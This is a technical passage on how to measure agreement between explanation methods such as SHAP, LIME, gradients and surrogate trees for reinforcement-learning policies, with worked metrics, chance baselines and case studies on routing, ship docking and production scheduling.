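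Suppose a score depends on one feature $x$, which is 0 at the reference and 1 at the input. One possible score is $f(x) = x$. Another rises steeply to 2 at $x = 0.5$, then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 1$ and continuing to fall. Both scores are 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so any method that satisfies completeness must give the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases. Yet a small increase in the feature from $x = 1$ raises the first score and lowers the second. Integrated gradients and SHAP would agree on the second function, but a user who read the positive attribution as "more of this feature means more braking" would be wrong.

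Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a hypothesis test. A user who sees only the attribution has to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. Each behaviour has a worst-case chance of a correct decision, which is the user's lowest chance over all models that behave that way. If the user ignores the attribution and guesses at random, the two chances add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution guarantees a higher total, provided that the reference distribution includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest and the class of possible models is rich enough to contain many piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. Conversely, models with different attributions can behave identically near the input.

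This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that attributions of a particular trained policy are uninformative, although Bilodeau and colleagues found that these methods also failed on average in experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets. The result doesn't apply to linear models, or to the plain gradient when changes are infinitesimal, because the gradient describes the effect of such changes correctly by definition. Shapley values can still be used to divide up a total, as long as nobody reads the shares as predictions of what would happen if a feature changed.

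How far a gradient can be trusted away from the point where it was computed depends on what else is known about the function. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if the function could be any polynomial, knowing its value and gradient at one point rules out some candidates but places no limit on the values at other points. The gradient becomes informative if there is a bound on how fast the slope can change. If the slope is $s$ and can change by at most $\beta$ per unit of the feature, increasing the feature by $\lambda$ raises the score by at least $\lambda s - \beta\lambda^2/2$. For example, if the braking score rises by 0.02 per metre and this slope can change by at most 0.004 with each further metre, any increase of less than 10 metres is certain to raise the score. Many policies use ReLU units, whose output is zero up to a threshold and then rises. The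 slope of such a network jumps, so no such bound exists for the network as a whole.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of defining the question precisely and querying the model many times. To learn how the car responds to the gap, an analyst can run the policy at a series of gaps between 15 and 25 metres, keeping the two speeds fixed, and record the probability of braking at each. For a policy with few inputs, this takes less computation than exact Shapley values, and it measures the response that the user would otherwise have to infer from an attribution.

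## How agreement is measured over an episode

An analyst can compare two explanations only if they have the same form. Two attributions over the same features already have the same form, but a decision tree, a counterfactual or a heat map must be converted first, and each conversion loses information. The analyst then picks a similarity measure, calculates it for every logged state and combines the results over episodes. Each of these choices can change the final score substantially, even when the policy and the explanations stay the same.

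### Converting explanations to a common form

For a surrogate tree, the simplest conversion keeps the set of features tested on the path to the decision. For the braking rule quoted earlier, these are the gap and the two speeds. The set leaves out the thresholds, so a tree that brakes below 30 metres looks identical to one that brakes below 10. It also leaves out how much each feature mattered. The depth of a test is a poor substitute, because the training algorithm puts a test near the root when it separates many states in the whole data set. The same test may be irrelevant to the decision at hand, for example because both branches below it lead to braking. The analyst can find such tests by sending the state down the other branch and checking whether the action changes.

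Logical rules convert in the same way, but their vocabulary limits which attributions they can match. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) learn rules from records of an agent's states and actions. One of their agents drives a car across a junction. It observes the position, velocity and heading of up to fifteen vehicles, but the rules can use only statements such as "another vehicle is close" or "another vehicle is in the same lane", which the researchers compute from positions alone. If an attribution ranks another car's velocity first, no rule can match it, whatever the policy relies on.

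Reducing a counterfactual to the set of features that changed discards the size and direction of the change, which users often want to know. Counterfactuals can also tie in distance. In the taxi game that Elashkin and Grumberg studied, moving the passenger to another landmark changed the action, as did moving the taxi by one cell, and both changes count as one step. The analyst then has to compare each set separately or merge them. The tie depends on how the analyst describes the state, because the distance adds up the differences in numerical features but counts one for each category that changes, and the passenger's location is a category. If the analyst stored it as grid coordinates instead, moving the passenger between landmarks would count as several steps, and the tie would disappear.

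A tree path or a counterfactual gives an unranked set of features, so the natural comparison is with the same number of top features from the attribution. A path that tests every feature will match any attribution perfectly, which makes the result uninformative.

Heat maps score pixels, but people usually make claims about objects, such as the ball or the paddle in Pong. Converting pixel scores to object scores requires a mask that marks which pixels belong to which object, and a rule for combining their scores. Suppose a ball covers 8 pixels with a score of 0.05 each, and a paddle covers 64 pixels with a score of 0.01 each. The paddle ranks first by total score, 0.64 to 0.40, but the ball ranks first by average. Neither the total nor the average shows which part of the paddle mattered, and scores on the empty background are lost unless the analyst counts the background as an object. Coarse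 maps add another error. Greydanus and colleagues interpolate between the pixels they score, so part of the score for a small ball lands on the pixels around it.

Size also matters when the inputs are not pixels. *Constraint-Anchored Attribution* (2026) finds that in routing policies, inputs stored as large arrays collect more total gradient than smaller ones, even when the constraint they describe is not the one limiting the solution. Adding up gradients by group can therefore rank the wrong constraint first. Adding up the Shapley values of individual features only approximates the value for the group as a whole. In the braking example, the two speeds have Shapley values of 0.16 and 0.10, which total 0.26, while treating them as a single feature gives 0.27. The gap is small here, but it can be large when features interact strongly.

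Afifi shows how much the level of grouping affects the agreement score. For policies that plan delivery rounds, Afifi adds up absolute attributions by customer, and separately by type of constraint, such as time windows or vehicle capacity. Gradient explanations of policies trained from different random starting points had the same top customer about half the time, but the same top constraint type 63 to 99 per cent of the time. Part of this difference is due to chance, since a random match is more likely among four constraint types than among 50 customers. These figures compare one method across several policies, but grouping can have the same effect when comparing several methods on one policy.

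Saulières describes work that calculates SHAP values for each state of an episode and plots each feature's importance over time. Comparing these curves with a ranking of time steps requires reducing them to one number per step, such as the sum of the absolute scores, which no longer shows which features mattered. That sum may not measure the importance of the step either. SHAP values are large when the action is far from its average, and a car can brake hard where braking makes little difference to the return. A short list of selected moments loses even more information. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV leaves out states that resemble ones it has already chosen, so a missing moment may be unimportant or may be nearly identical to an important one. It is better to compare the importance scores from before that selection.

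### Measures and the claims they test

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies about what they count as a disagreement between explanations. All of them used methods such as LIME and SHAP daily, and 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction. They typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features. Of the 25, 21 said explanations disagree when the top features differ, 19 when a top feature has a different sign, 18 when the top features come in a different order, and 16 when particular features of interest come in a different order. For example, one interviewee often checked whether salary mattered more than credit score in loan decisions. Almost nobody compared the scores themselves. A LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different kinds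 of number, and 24 of the 25 considered values from different methods incomparable.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them look only at the top $k$ features, ranked by absolute score. If $T_k(E)$ is the set of top features in explanation $E$, then

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_k(E_1) \cap T_k(E_2)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both rankings. Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. A less strict version of rank agreement gives partial credit to features whose positions are close.

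The other two measures use all the features, or a subset that the user cares about. Spearman's rank correlation is based on the difference $d_i$ between feature $i$'s positions in the two rankings. With $n$ features and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Afifi uses Jaccard overlap for the top three customers. This is the number of features the two sets share divided by the number that appear in either, so it also works for sets of different sizes, such as the features on two tree paths.

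As an example, take two attributions for the same action of a policy with six features:

$$E_1 = (0.50,\ -0.30,\ 0.10,\ 0.05,\ 0.03,\ 0.02)$$
$$E_2 = (0.40,\ 0.35,\ 0.02,\ -0.20,\ 0.03,\ 0.01)$$

With $k = 3$, the top features are 1, 2 and 3 in $E_1$, and 1, 2 and 4 in $E_2$. The last column below gives the average score when both rankings and all the signs are random.

| Measure | Claim it tests | Score | Random average |
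|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The same features matter most | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Rank agreement | They matter in the same order | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Sign agreement | They push the output the same way | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Signed rank agreement | Same features, order and direction | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Jaccard overlap | The two sets are similar | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Spearman, absolute scores | The whole ranking is similar | 0.83 | 0.00 |
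| Pairwise rank agreement | "This feature matters more than that one" | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Features 1 and 2 rank first and second in both explanations, so feature agreement and rank agreement are both two thirds. Feature 2 has a negative score in $E_1$ and a positive one in $E_2$, so the two measures that include signs are only one third. The explanations therefore disagree about whether feature 2 made the action more likely, even though their Spearman correlation is 0.83. That correlation ranks the absolute scores. Ranking the signed scores instead gives 0.14, so a published correlation is hard to interpret without knowing which scores were ranked.

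The choice of $k$ also affects the score. Feature agreement is 1 for $k = 2$, 0.67 for $k = 3$, 0.75 for $k = 4$ and 1 again for $k = 5$. Rank agreement falls from 1 at $k = 2$ to 0.4 at $k = 5$. An analyst who picks $k$ after seeing the results can largely determine the score, so the analyst should fix $k$ beforehand, ideally at the number of features that users will read.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

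A feature agreement of two thirds sounds respectable, but it is weak evidence when there are only six features. There are 20 ways to choose three features out of six. Compared with any given top three, one of these sets matches completely, nine share two features, nine share one and one shares none. Two random top-3 sets therefore have at least two features in common half the time. In general, if there are $n$ features, the chance of sharing exactly $m$ of the top $k$ is

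$$P(m) = \frac{\binom{k}{m}\binom{n-k}{k-m}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the average feature agreement is $k/n$. One correction subtracts this average from the score and divides by the largest possible improvement on it. In the example, that gives (0.67 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.33.

High scores on the other measures are less likely to arise by chance. Random rankings of six features reach a rank agreement of two thirds or more about 8 per cent of the time, and a Spearman correlation of 0.83 or more about 3 per cent of the time. The same two explanations can therefore seem to agree no better than chance on one measure and fairly well on another. Random rankings are also a lenient baseline, because two methods may agree more than that even on a policy with randomised weights. Their agreement on such a policy gives a stricter floor, and the variation between reruns of a single method sets the ceiling.

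### Comparing heat maps

With thousands of pixels, the top $k$ means little, and analysts usually compare whole maps. Structural similarity (SSIM) moves a small window over both maps and compares what it contains. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the mean scores in the two windows, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ the variances and $\sigma_{12}$ the covariance, then

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_1\mu_2 + c_1)(2\sigma_{12} + c_2)}{(\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + c_1)(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + c_2)}$$

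where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows tests whether the maps show the same local pattern of bright and dark areas. Both maps need the same scale first, because SSIM also penalises a difference in overall brightness.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* compares saliency maps using SSIM, Spearman correlation and histograms of oriented gradients, which capture edge directions. The researchers first adjusted the settings of all three measures until 100 pairs of random maps scored close to zero, with averages between 0.009 and 0.037. They then compared maps for a trained agent with maps for the same agent after randomising its weights. LIME's maps scored as very similar on the edge measure but not on the other two. This is probably because LIME gives one score to each segment of the image and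 the segments are the same for both agents, so the edges between them match even if the scores don't. The edge measure would also overstate the agreement between two methods that share a segmentation.

In that comparison, the researchers also measured the similarity with one map inverted and kept the higher value, so that a change of sign alone would not count as a difference. This makes sense when testing whether a map depends on the weights. It would be a mistake when measuring agreement between methods if the signs have meaning, because two opposite explanations would count as a perfect match.

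Tied pixels can distort Spearman correlations between images, for example when all the black pixels of an Atari screen score zero because the reference image is black too. If one map of 100 pixels highlights only the first pixel and another highlights only the last, their correlation is −0.01 when tied pixels correctly receive their average rank. If the software instead ranks tied pixels by their position in the image, the ranks of 99 pixels differ by only one between the maps, and the correlation is 0.94. Running the code on two such maps can reveal this error.

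### How much common methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues applied their measures to explanations of predictive models, not policies. They compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, and gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the value of the feature. Two of their four data sets are tables. One describes 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features, and the model predicts the risk category that COMPAS, a commercial tool, assigned them. The other describes 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features. They trained logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks on both tables, and also used classifiers of news articles and images. For the methods that rely on sampling, they increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so sampling noise should account for little of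 the disagreement.

For the neural network trained on the COMPAS data, most of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some of the defendants. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the first two methods disagreed strongly with the last two. This fits the fact that the first two measure slopes and the last two measure contributions. Feature agreement was relatively high, but Krishna and colleagues calculated it for the top five of seven features. Any two sets of five share at least three features, so the score cannot fall below 0.6, and random rankings average 0.71.

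Disagreement was stronger for the loan data, and strongest for text. For text, the researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average item, and rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. They suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features, because more features allow more rankings. Random rankings of 44 words would have a rank agreement of about 0.02, so even these low scores can be above chance.

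The image results varied most. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues take this as a sign that the size of the scored units may matter a great deal. But the two pairs also use different methods, so the gap could come from either. Averaging the pixel scores within each segment and recalculating the correlation would separate the two effects.

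In a separate study of how people deal with such conflicts, Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, five pairs of explanations each. For each pair of methods, they used the defendant for whom the two rankings were most similar. Even so, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68 per cent of cases. They gave three main reasons for choosing one explanation over the other: one method had better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33 per cent), one explanation matched their intuition (32 per cent), or LIME and SHAP were better suited to tables (23 per cent). Choosing by intuition favours plausibility over faithfulness, and the other two reasons don't depend on the particular explanations shown.

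Of the 19 participants who described their own work, 14 had encountered disagreements. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to resolve the conflict. The other two proposed measuring something else, such as fidelity. Krishna and colleagues report that 86 per cent of participants used ad hoc heuristics or were unsure, but this figure refers to 12 of the 14 who had encountered disagreements, not to all 25 participants.

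### Why a thousand frames are not a thousand observations

Different defendants can reasonably count as separate observations. Krishna and colleagues average agreement over all of them and report standard errors below 0.01 for the COMPAS network. Neighbouring frames of an episode are less independent. The gap to the car in front hardly changes in a tenth of a second, so these frames get nearly the same explanations and agreement scores.

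The lag-one correlation $r$ is the correlation between the agreement scores of neighbouring frames. In a first-order model, each score depends on the past only through the score just before it. A run of $n$ frames then carries about as much information about the average as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent frames. For 1,000 frames and $r = 0.95$, this is 1,000 × 0.05/1.95, or about 26. Suppose the average agreement is 0.60 and single frames vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.30. Treating the frames as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.58 to 0.62. With 26 effective frames, the interval is 0.48 to 0.72, and the analyst can no longer rule out that the true average is 0.5.

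For each game, the Atari benchmark calculates 99 per cent confidence bands from 1,000 states in a stream of gameplay, and the bands are so narrow that they are barely visible. If the calculation treated those states as independent but their scores had a lag-one correlation of 0.95, the correct bands would be about six times as wide. The largest differences between methods would probably still be clear with the wider bands, but small ones might not.

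Explaining every frame also wastes computing time. With $r = 0.95$, scores 20 frames apart have a correlation of about 0.36, so explaining every 20th of the 1,000 frames gives 50 scores with about as much information as 24 independent ones. That is nearly as much information as all 1,000 frames provide, for a twentieth of the computation. In the Atari benchmark, the slowest LIME settings took 34 seconds per map, or over nine hours for 1,000 frames and under half an hour for 50. The analyst can use the time saved to explain more episodes.

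The first-order model is often too optimistic. It assumes that the correlation fades steadily, to 0.60 after 10 frames and 0.08 after 50. In practice, all the frames of an episode may share something that never fades, such as a slow lead car or a difficult starting position. It is safer to resample whole episodes:

1. Calculate the agreement score for every chosen frame and keep the scores grouped by episode.
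2. Draw as many episodes as there are in the log, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate the average agreement over the drawn episodes.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages.

Resampling whole episodes needs no estimate of the correlation between frames, because each episode's frames stay together. To compare two pairs of methods, the analyst draws the same episodes for both and records the difference in agreement each time. With only a handful of episodes, the interval tends to be too narrow, and it is more honest to list each episode's average. If the log contains a single long episode, the analyst can resample blocks of consecutive frames that are much longer than the correlation lasts, but the result then applies only to that episode. Similarly, an interval from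 one trained policy describes only that policy, so a claim about a training method needs several policies trained from different starting points.

When episodes differ in length, the average agreement can depend on whether it is taken over frames or over episodes. Suppose nine episodes of 100 frames each have an agreement of 0.8, and one episode of 1,100 frames, in which the agent got stuck, has an agreement of 0.3. Averaging over frames gives 0.53, which describes agreement on a randomly chosen decision, and averaging over episodes gives 0.75, which describes agreement in a typical run.

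The analyst also has to compare the explanations at each step before averaging over the episode. Suppose one method gives two features the scores (1, 0) at one step and (0, 1) at the next, and another method gives (0, 1) and then (1, 0). The methods disagree completely at both steps, but their average scores are both (0.5, 0.5), so a bar chart of average importance over the episode would look the same for each.

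### Agreement by action, by phase and by choice of states

An overall average mostly reflects the most common action. Suppose a car holds its speed in 90 per cent of steps, accelerates in 5 per cent and brakes in 5 per cent, and the agreement scores for these actions are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The average is 0.86, although the two methods hardly agree about braking, which is probably the action that most needs explaining. Elashkin and Grumberg found that a trained policy can treat actions very differently. In their taxi game, the region of unchanged action had only 3 states for a pick-up but 125 for a decision to drive south. Almost any change would overturn the decision to pick up, so an average over both kinds of action would not describe either one accurately.

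Veronese and colleagues report how well their rules fit an agent separately for each action. Their activation rate measures how often the rules imply an action when the agent takes it. It can show, for instance, that the rules account for slowing down but not for speeding up. But a set of rules that implied every action in every state would get a perfect score, so the analyst should also count how often the rules imply an action that the agent didn't take.

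Phases of a task, such as the pushing, grasping and pulling in the lever study, need the same treatment. The analyst should define the phases from the log, for example by whether the gripper is closed, before looking at the agreement scores, to avoid drawing the boundaries where the scores happen to change. Rare actions and short phases may come from very few episodes, so each score needs its own interval from resampled episodes and a count of the episodes that contributed. The share of states with very low agreement is also useful, because an acceptable average can include states in which the two rankings are nearly reversed.

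The score also depends on which states the analyst includes. A test on the Atari benchmark examined how well small samples represent a longer run. It ranked 28 settings of the occlusion method by their performance on 1,000 Pac-Man states, then checked whether samples of 10 states gave the same ranking. Ten of the samples were random, and variants of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selected another 12. When the algorithm allowed similar states, its samples did worse than random ones. When it strictly required diversity, its best sample reproduced the full ranking with a Spearman correlation of 0.96 when measured by the advantage of the chosen action, and 0.95 when measured by its Q-value. These figures somewhat overstate how well the selection method works, because they come from the best of 22 samples on one game.

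A sample of states can rank settings correctly and still give a misleading average agreement. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV favours states with widely spread Q-values, where agreement may be higher or lower than in the rest of the episode. To estimate agreement over the whole episode, an analyst should sample states at regular intervals or at random. An analyst interested in critical moments can select states by importance, but should then report the result as agreement at critical moments, along with the selection rule and the share of the episode covered.

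## What comparisons on trained policies have found

Only a few studies have run several explanation methods on the same trained policy, and most did so to describe the policy rather than to measure agreement between the methods. The policies plan delivery rounds, dock ships, schedule production, run compressors, and attack or defend simulated computer networks.

### Delivery routing

Afifi made the most detailed comparison. The policies plan routes to 50 customers by repeatedly choosing the next one to visit, under any mix of constraints on vehicle capacity, delivery times and distance. The six variants combine three encoders, which turn the problem into the network's internal numbers, with two decoders, which pick the next customer. One encoder uses attention, and the other two represent the customers as a graph. The "hard-mask" decoder blocks every customer that would break a constraint.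 The "recourse" decoder blocks only customers already visited, and training penalised the policy for breaking constraints. The hard-mask policies find routes that cost 1.4 to 1.8 per cent more than the best known ones, and the recourse policies come within about 3 per cent, so the explanations describe competent policies.

Afifi explained the decisions with gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 128 problems, then added up the absolute scores by type of constraint. Gradients and integrated gradients ranked different constraints first for the attention encoder. Gradients gave about 60 per cent of the total to capacity and demand, while integrated gradients gave the largest share, over 40 per cent, to time windows. Both methods ranked geometry first for the graph encoders. DeepLIFT assigned much more of the total to an "other" group, which holds the running state of the route.

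Part of this conflict may come from the inputs' units, because Afifi compared plain gradients with integrated gradients without the rescaling recommended earlier. If the network receives demands as small fractions and times as larger numbers, integrated gradients would tend to attribute more to time windows than plain gradients do, regardless of what the policy relies on. Rescaling the gradients would show how much of the conflict remains.

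The three methods agreed on the direction of the decoder's effect but not on its size. Switching from the hard mask to recourse raised the share of the "other" group by 7 to 11 percentage points under gradients and integrated gradients, and by about 20 under DeepLIFT, which is two to three times as much. Afifi concludes that recourse policies rely more on the running state of the route and less on the raw inputs.

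The shift may also arise because the "other" group is larger in the recourse decoder, which receives extra inputs at each step, including remaining capacity and spare time. As noted earlier, larger groups tend to collect more attribution. Running the three methods on both decoders with randomised weights would test this. If the "other" share still rose by a similar amount, the agreement would reflect Afifi's network design rather than what the networks learned.

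### Equal deletion scores and different stories

To test whether the highlighted inputs affect the decision, Afifi also disturbed the data of the customer with the highest attribution and checked whether the policy then chose a different customer. With gradients, the choice changed in 46 to 52 per cent of steps, depending on the variant. Averaged over the six variants, the three methods' scores were within 0.02 of each other. Afifi infers that explanations can differ and still be equally faithful.

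The test can't show which method is right about constraints, because it disturbs everything about a customer at once. If gradients and integrated gradients both rank customer 17 first, one because of the customer's demand and the other because of the closing time, they get the same score whichever constraint matters. To find out which method is right, an analyst would have to disturb only the demands, then only the time windows, and compare how often the decision changes.

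The equal scores might also have a trivial cause. When a policy decides to visit customer 17, that customer's data may well get the highest attribution, and disturbing them could easily change the choice. Any method that highlights the chosen customer would then score well. A useful control would be to disturb the chosen customer's data every time, without using an explanation, and check whether the attribution methods score any better.

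Oddly, in all six variants, disturbing the top three customers lowered the log-probability of the chosen action less than disturbing only the top one. With gradients and the attention encoder under the hard mask, the drop was 6.37 for the top customer, which divides the probability by about 580, and 4.56 for the top three, which divides it by about 96. One possible reason is that the top three often include customers that compete with the chosen one, so disturbing them removes some of that competition. If so, disturbing more customers is not a stricter test of the ranking.

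### Agreement between retrained policies

A separate experiment compared explanations from the same method across different policies. Afifi trained four copies of each variant from different random starting points and compared the gradient explanations for all six pairs of copies. The results, mentioned earlier, show whether retraining changes the explanation, but not whether a second method would support it.

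The table puts the agreement on constraint types beside the deletion test, which Afifi repeated on copies with randomised weights.

| Encoder | Decision changes, trained | Decision changes, random weights | Same top constraint, hard mask | Same top constraint, recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Graph | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Graph with expert sub-networks | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

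Disturbing the top customer changed the trained attention policies' decisions about 1.7 times as often as it changed the random ones'. The ratios for the two graph encoders were about 4.2 and 3.5. Afifi takes this as a sign that part of the attention encoder's attribution comes from its architecture. But the log-probability fell by only 0.01 on average in the random attention network, against 6.18 in the trained ones. An untrained network gives many customers nearly equal scores, so a tiny disturbance can change which one comes first. The random network's high rate of changed decisions may therefore reflect only these near-equal scores.

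The attention encoder also has the highest agreement on constraint types, but that figure needs a similar control. A method that returned capacity at every step, whatever the policy had learned, would produce perfect agreement between copies. Agreement was near 1 only with gradients, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT gave 0.63 to 0.85. Even 0.63 could arise by chance. If the method returned one constraint type in 76 per cent of steps and a second type in the rest, independently for each copy, two copies would match in 0.76² + 0.24², or about 64 per cent, of steps. Measuring how often the results match for copies with random weights would give a proper baseline.

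Agreement on individual customers was almost constant. The copies had the same top customer in 50 to 52 per cent of cases, and their top three overlapped by 0.51 to 0.52 on average. Random choice among 50 customers would match the top customer about 2 per cent of the time, so agreement was well above chance. Afifi attributes the remaining disagreement to near-ties, since many customers have similar scores and small differences in training can reorder them. Diverging routes could also cause disagreement. Copies that choose different customers early on face different situations at step ten, and Afifi doesn't specify whether the copies explained the same partial routes. Giving all four copies the same fixed set of partial routes would separate the two causes.

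A repetition with 100 customers gave similar deletion results for gradients, but it used only one trained policy per variant, so it provides no further evidence about agreement between copies.

### Surrogate trees beside SHAP and LIME

The earlier work on control mostly concerns ships. In the master's thesis *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees*, Carbone (2020) imitated a trained path-following policy with linear model trees. These are decision trees in which each leaf holds a linear formula for a region of states, instead of a fixed output. Multiplying each coefficient by the current value of its input gives that input's attribution. Deeper trees imitated the policy better but were harder to read. Carbone reports that the trees' attributions "appear comparable" to SHAP values for the original policy.

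The most direct claim of agreement in the ship studies is a judgement rather than a measurement. *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (2021) applies KernelSHAP, LIME and linear model trees to one docking policy. It discusses how suitable each method is and considers the explanations alongside important attributes of the agent. A later thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for the docking of a marine vessel* (2023), uses SHAP and LIME to describe two docking models with nine inputs and five control outputs. Both works are mainly about what the methods can offer an engineer or a captain.

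*Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2021) gives enough detail to show the difficulties a comparison with SHAP would face. The policy steers a simulated vessel into Trondheim harbour from up to 400 metres away. Its inputs are the distances to the berth, the heading, three velocities, the position of the nearest obstacle and whether the vessel has hit anything, and its outputs set the force and angle of two rear thrusters and the force of one at the front. The linear model tree that imitates the policy has 681 leaves. Over 1,000 episodes, the tree's outputs differed from the policy's by an average of 8 to 9 per cent of each output's range.

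The tree crashed about 3 per cent more often than the policy. The two behaved most differently in episodes where the policy itself failed, which an investigator would most want to explain. Gjærum and colleagues suggest using a large gap between tree and policy as an alarm. A comparison between methods can also use the gap to filter out cases where the tree doesn't reproduce the policy's action. In those cases the tree's attribution explains an action the policy didn't take, so its disagreement with SHAP is not evidence against SHAP.

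Even a tree that reproduces every action can disagree with SHAP, because the two use different reference inputs. Multiplying a coefficient by the input's value implies a reference of zero, which for the distance to the berth means being at the berth. The example below uses invented numbers for one leaf with two inputs, and its SHAP values assume that the leaf's formula holds everywhere.

| Input | Coefficient | Value at the berth | Average value | Tree's score | SHAP value |
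|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to berth | −0.8 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Distance to obstacle | 0.3 | 2 | 60 | 0.6 | −17.4 |

The tree attributes everything to the obstacle, while SHAP attributes most to the berth. Neither attribution is wrong, but the tree's score can't reflect the vessel's arrival because arriving sets the input to zero.

Something similar may explain one of the study's findings. Once the vessel had berthed, the tree assigned the most importance to the direction and distance of the nearest obstacle. Gjærum and colleagues noticed that these inputs were among those still changing, while the distances to the berth were almost constant, and concluded that the explanation was correct. But a changing input explains why the output changes from one step to the next, not necessarily the level of the output. For example, a vessel may hold still because it has reached the berth.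 Gjærum and colleagues also argue that a feed-forward network gives a different output for every input. This isn't true in general, and it can't be true of a continuous function from eight varying inputs to five outputs.

The tree's attributions also leave out the path to the leaf, which determines which formula applies. When the vessel crosses a threshold and the formula changes, the input that triggered the change may receive no attribution. Between about steps 250 and 750 of one episode, the attributions changed rapidly as the vessel passed from one region to another. SHAP values need not jump where the policy's response is smooth, so agreement is likely to be lower near the tree's thresholds.

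In a follow-up, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2021), Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues built smaller trees by fixing the order in which the algorithm could split on inputs: position and heading first, then obstacles, then velocities. Two of these trees have 100 and 312 leaves, compared with 467 for one built without the fixed order. The order matches the way guidance systems work, but it makes a path through the tree poor evidence of which inputs the policy relies on. An analyst who turned each path into a set of features would find position or heading near the top because the engineers had put it there.

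The same study merges eight inputs into four groups (distance to the berth, velocity, obstacle and heading) for ships' operators, who have little time to read. Merging makes chance agreement more likely. Two random rankings of the eight inputs have the same top input 12.5 per cent of the time, but their top inputs fall into the same group 28 per cent of the time, because three of the inputs are velocities, two describe the distance and two describe the obstacle.

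Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, also combined surrogates with SHAP on games. They recorded 1,000 episodes per environment, calculated SHAP values for the recorded states, and fitted decision trees, linear regression and logistic regression to the same data. They compared the surrogates by fidelity and by the score each achieved when it played the game, and decision trees generally did best.

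One Ms Pac-Man policy took the same action throughout its recorded episodes, and its SHAP values were close to zero for every feature. A surrogate that always predicts that action would have perfect fidelity, and any ranking of the features would be noise. It is therefore worth checking that the quantity being explained varies before comparing explanations.

### Production scheduling

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024) studied a policy that schedules jobs in a flow production, where products pass through a sequence of machines. They used DeepSHAP, which adapts DeepLIFT to estimate SHAP values, and Input × Gradient, which Krishna and colleagues also tested. The two would differ even for a linear policy because, as in the docking example, DeepSHAP measures each input against an average over background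 data, while Input × Gradient measures it against zero.

Fischer and colleagues' main contribution is requiring explanations to be falsifiable, meaning that some result could count against them. They complain that explanations rarely are. So they first wrote down hypotheses in plain language, drawing on knowledge of the factory, the agent's reward function and statistics of the production data, and then checked whether the explanations matched. For example, one could predict that a job close to its deadline gets a positive score for being scheduled next. A negative score would then contradict the hypothesis, and others would notice if someone invented a reason for it afterwards.

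Hypotheses also make it easier to compare two methods. DeepSHAP and Input × Gradient scores are different kinds of number, but both can confirm or contradict a prediction about direction. However, such predictions are easy to satisfy by chance. An uninformative method gets a single direction right half the time, and two unrelated ones both get it right a quarter of the time, so one confirmed hypothesis is weak evidence, while ten are much stronger evidence.

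Confirming the hypothesis is also better evidence that an explanation is plausible than that it is faithful. A reward function reflects what the engineers wanted the policy to do, but the policy may have found another way to earn the reward. A faithful explanation that revealed this would contradict the hypothesis, and the analyst would have to decide whether the policy or the explanation was at fault. Two methods that contradict the hypothesis in the same way would be more interesting than two that confirm it, because the analyst could not have produced that agreement by choosing whichever explanation looked right.

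### Compressed air

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* compares SHAP values with gradients for a policy that sets the output of compressors in a tool factory. The policy observes the pressure, a forecast of demand over the next few steps and the current level of each compressor. Both methods ranked pressure first in all four configurations tested, which had one or three compressors and one, three or five forecasts.

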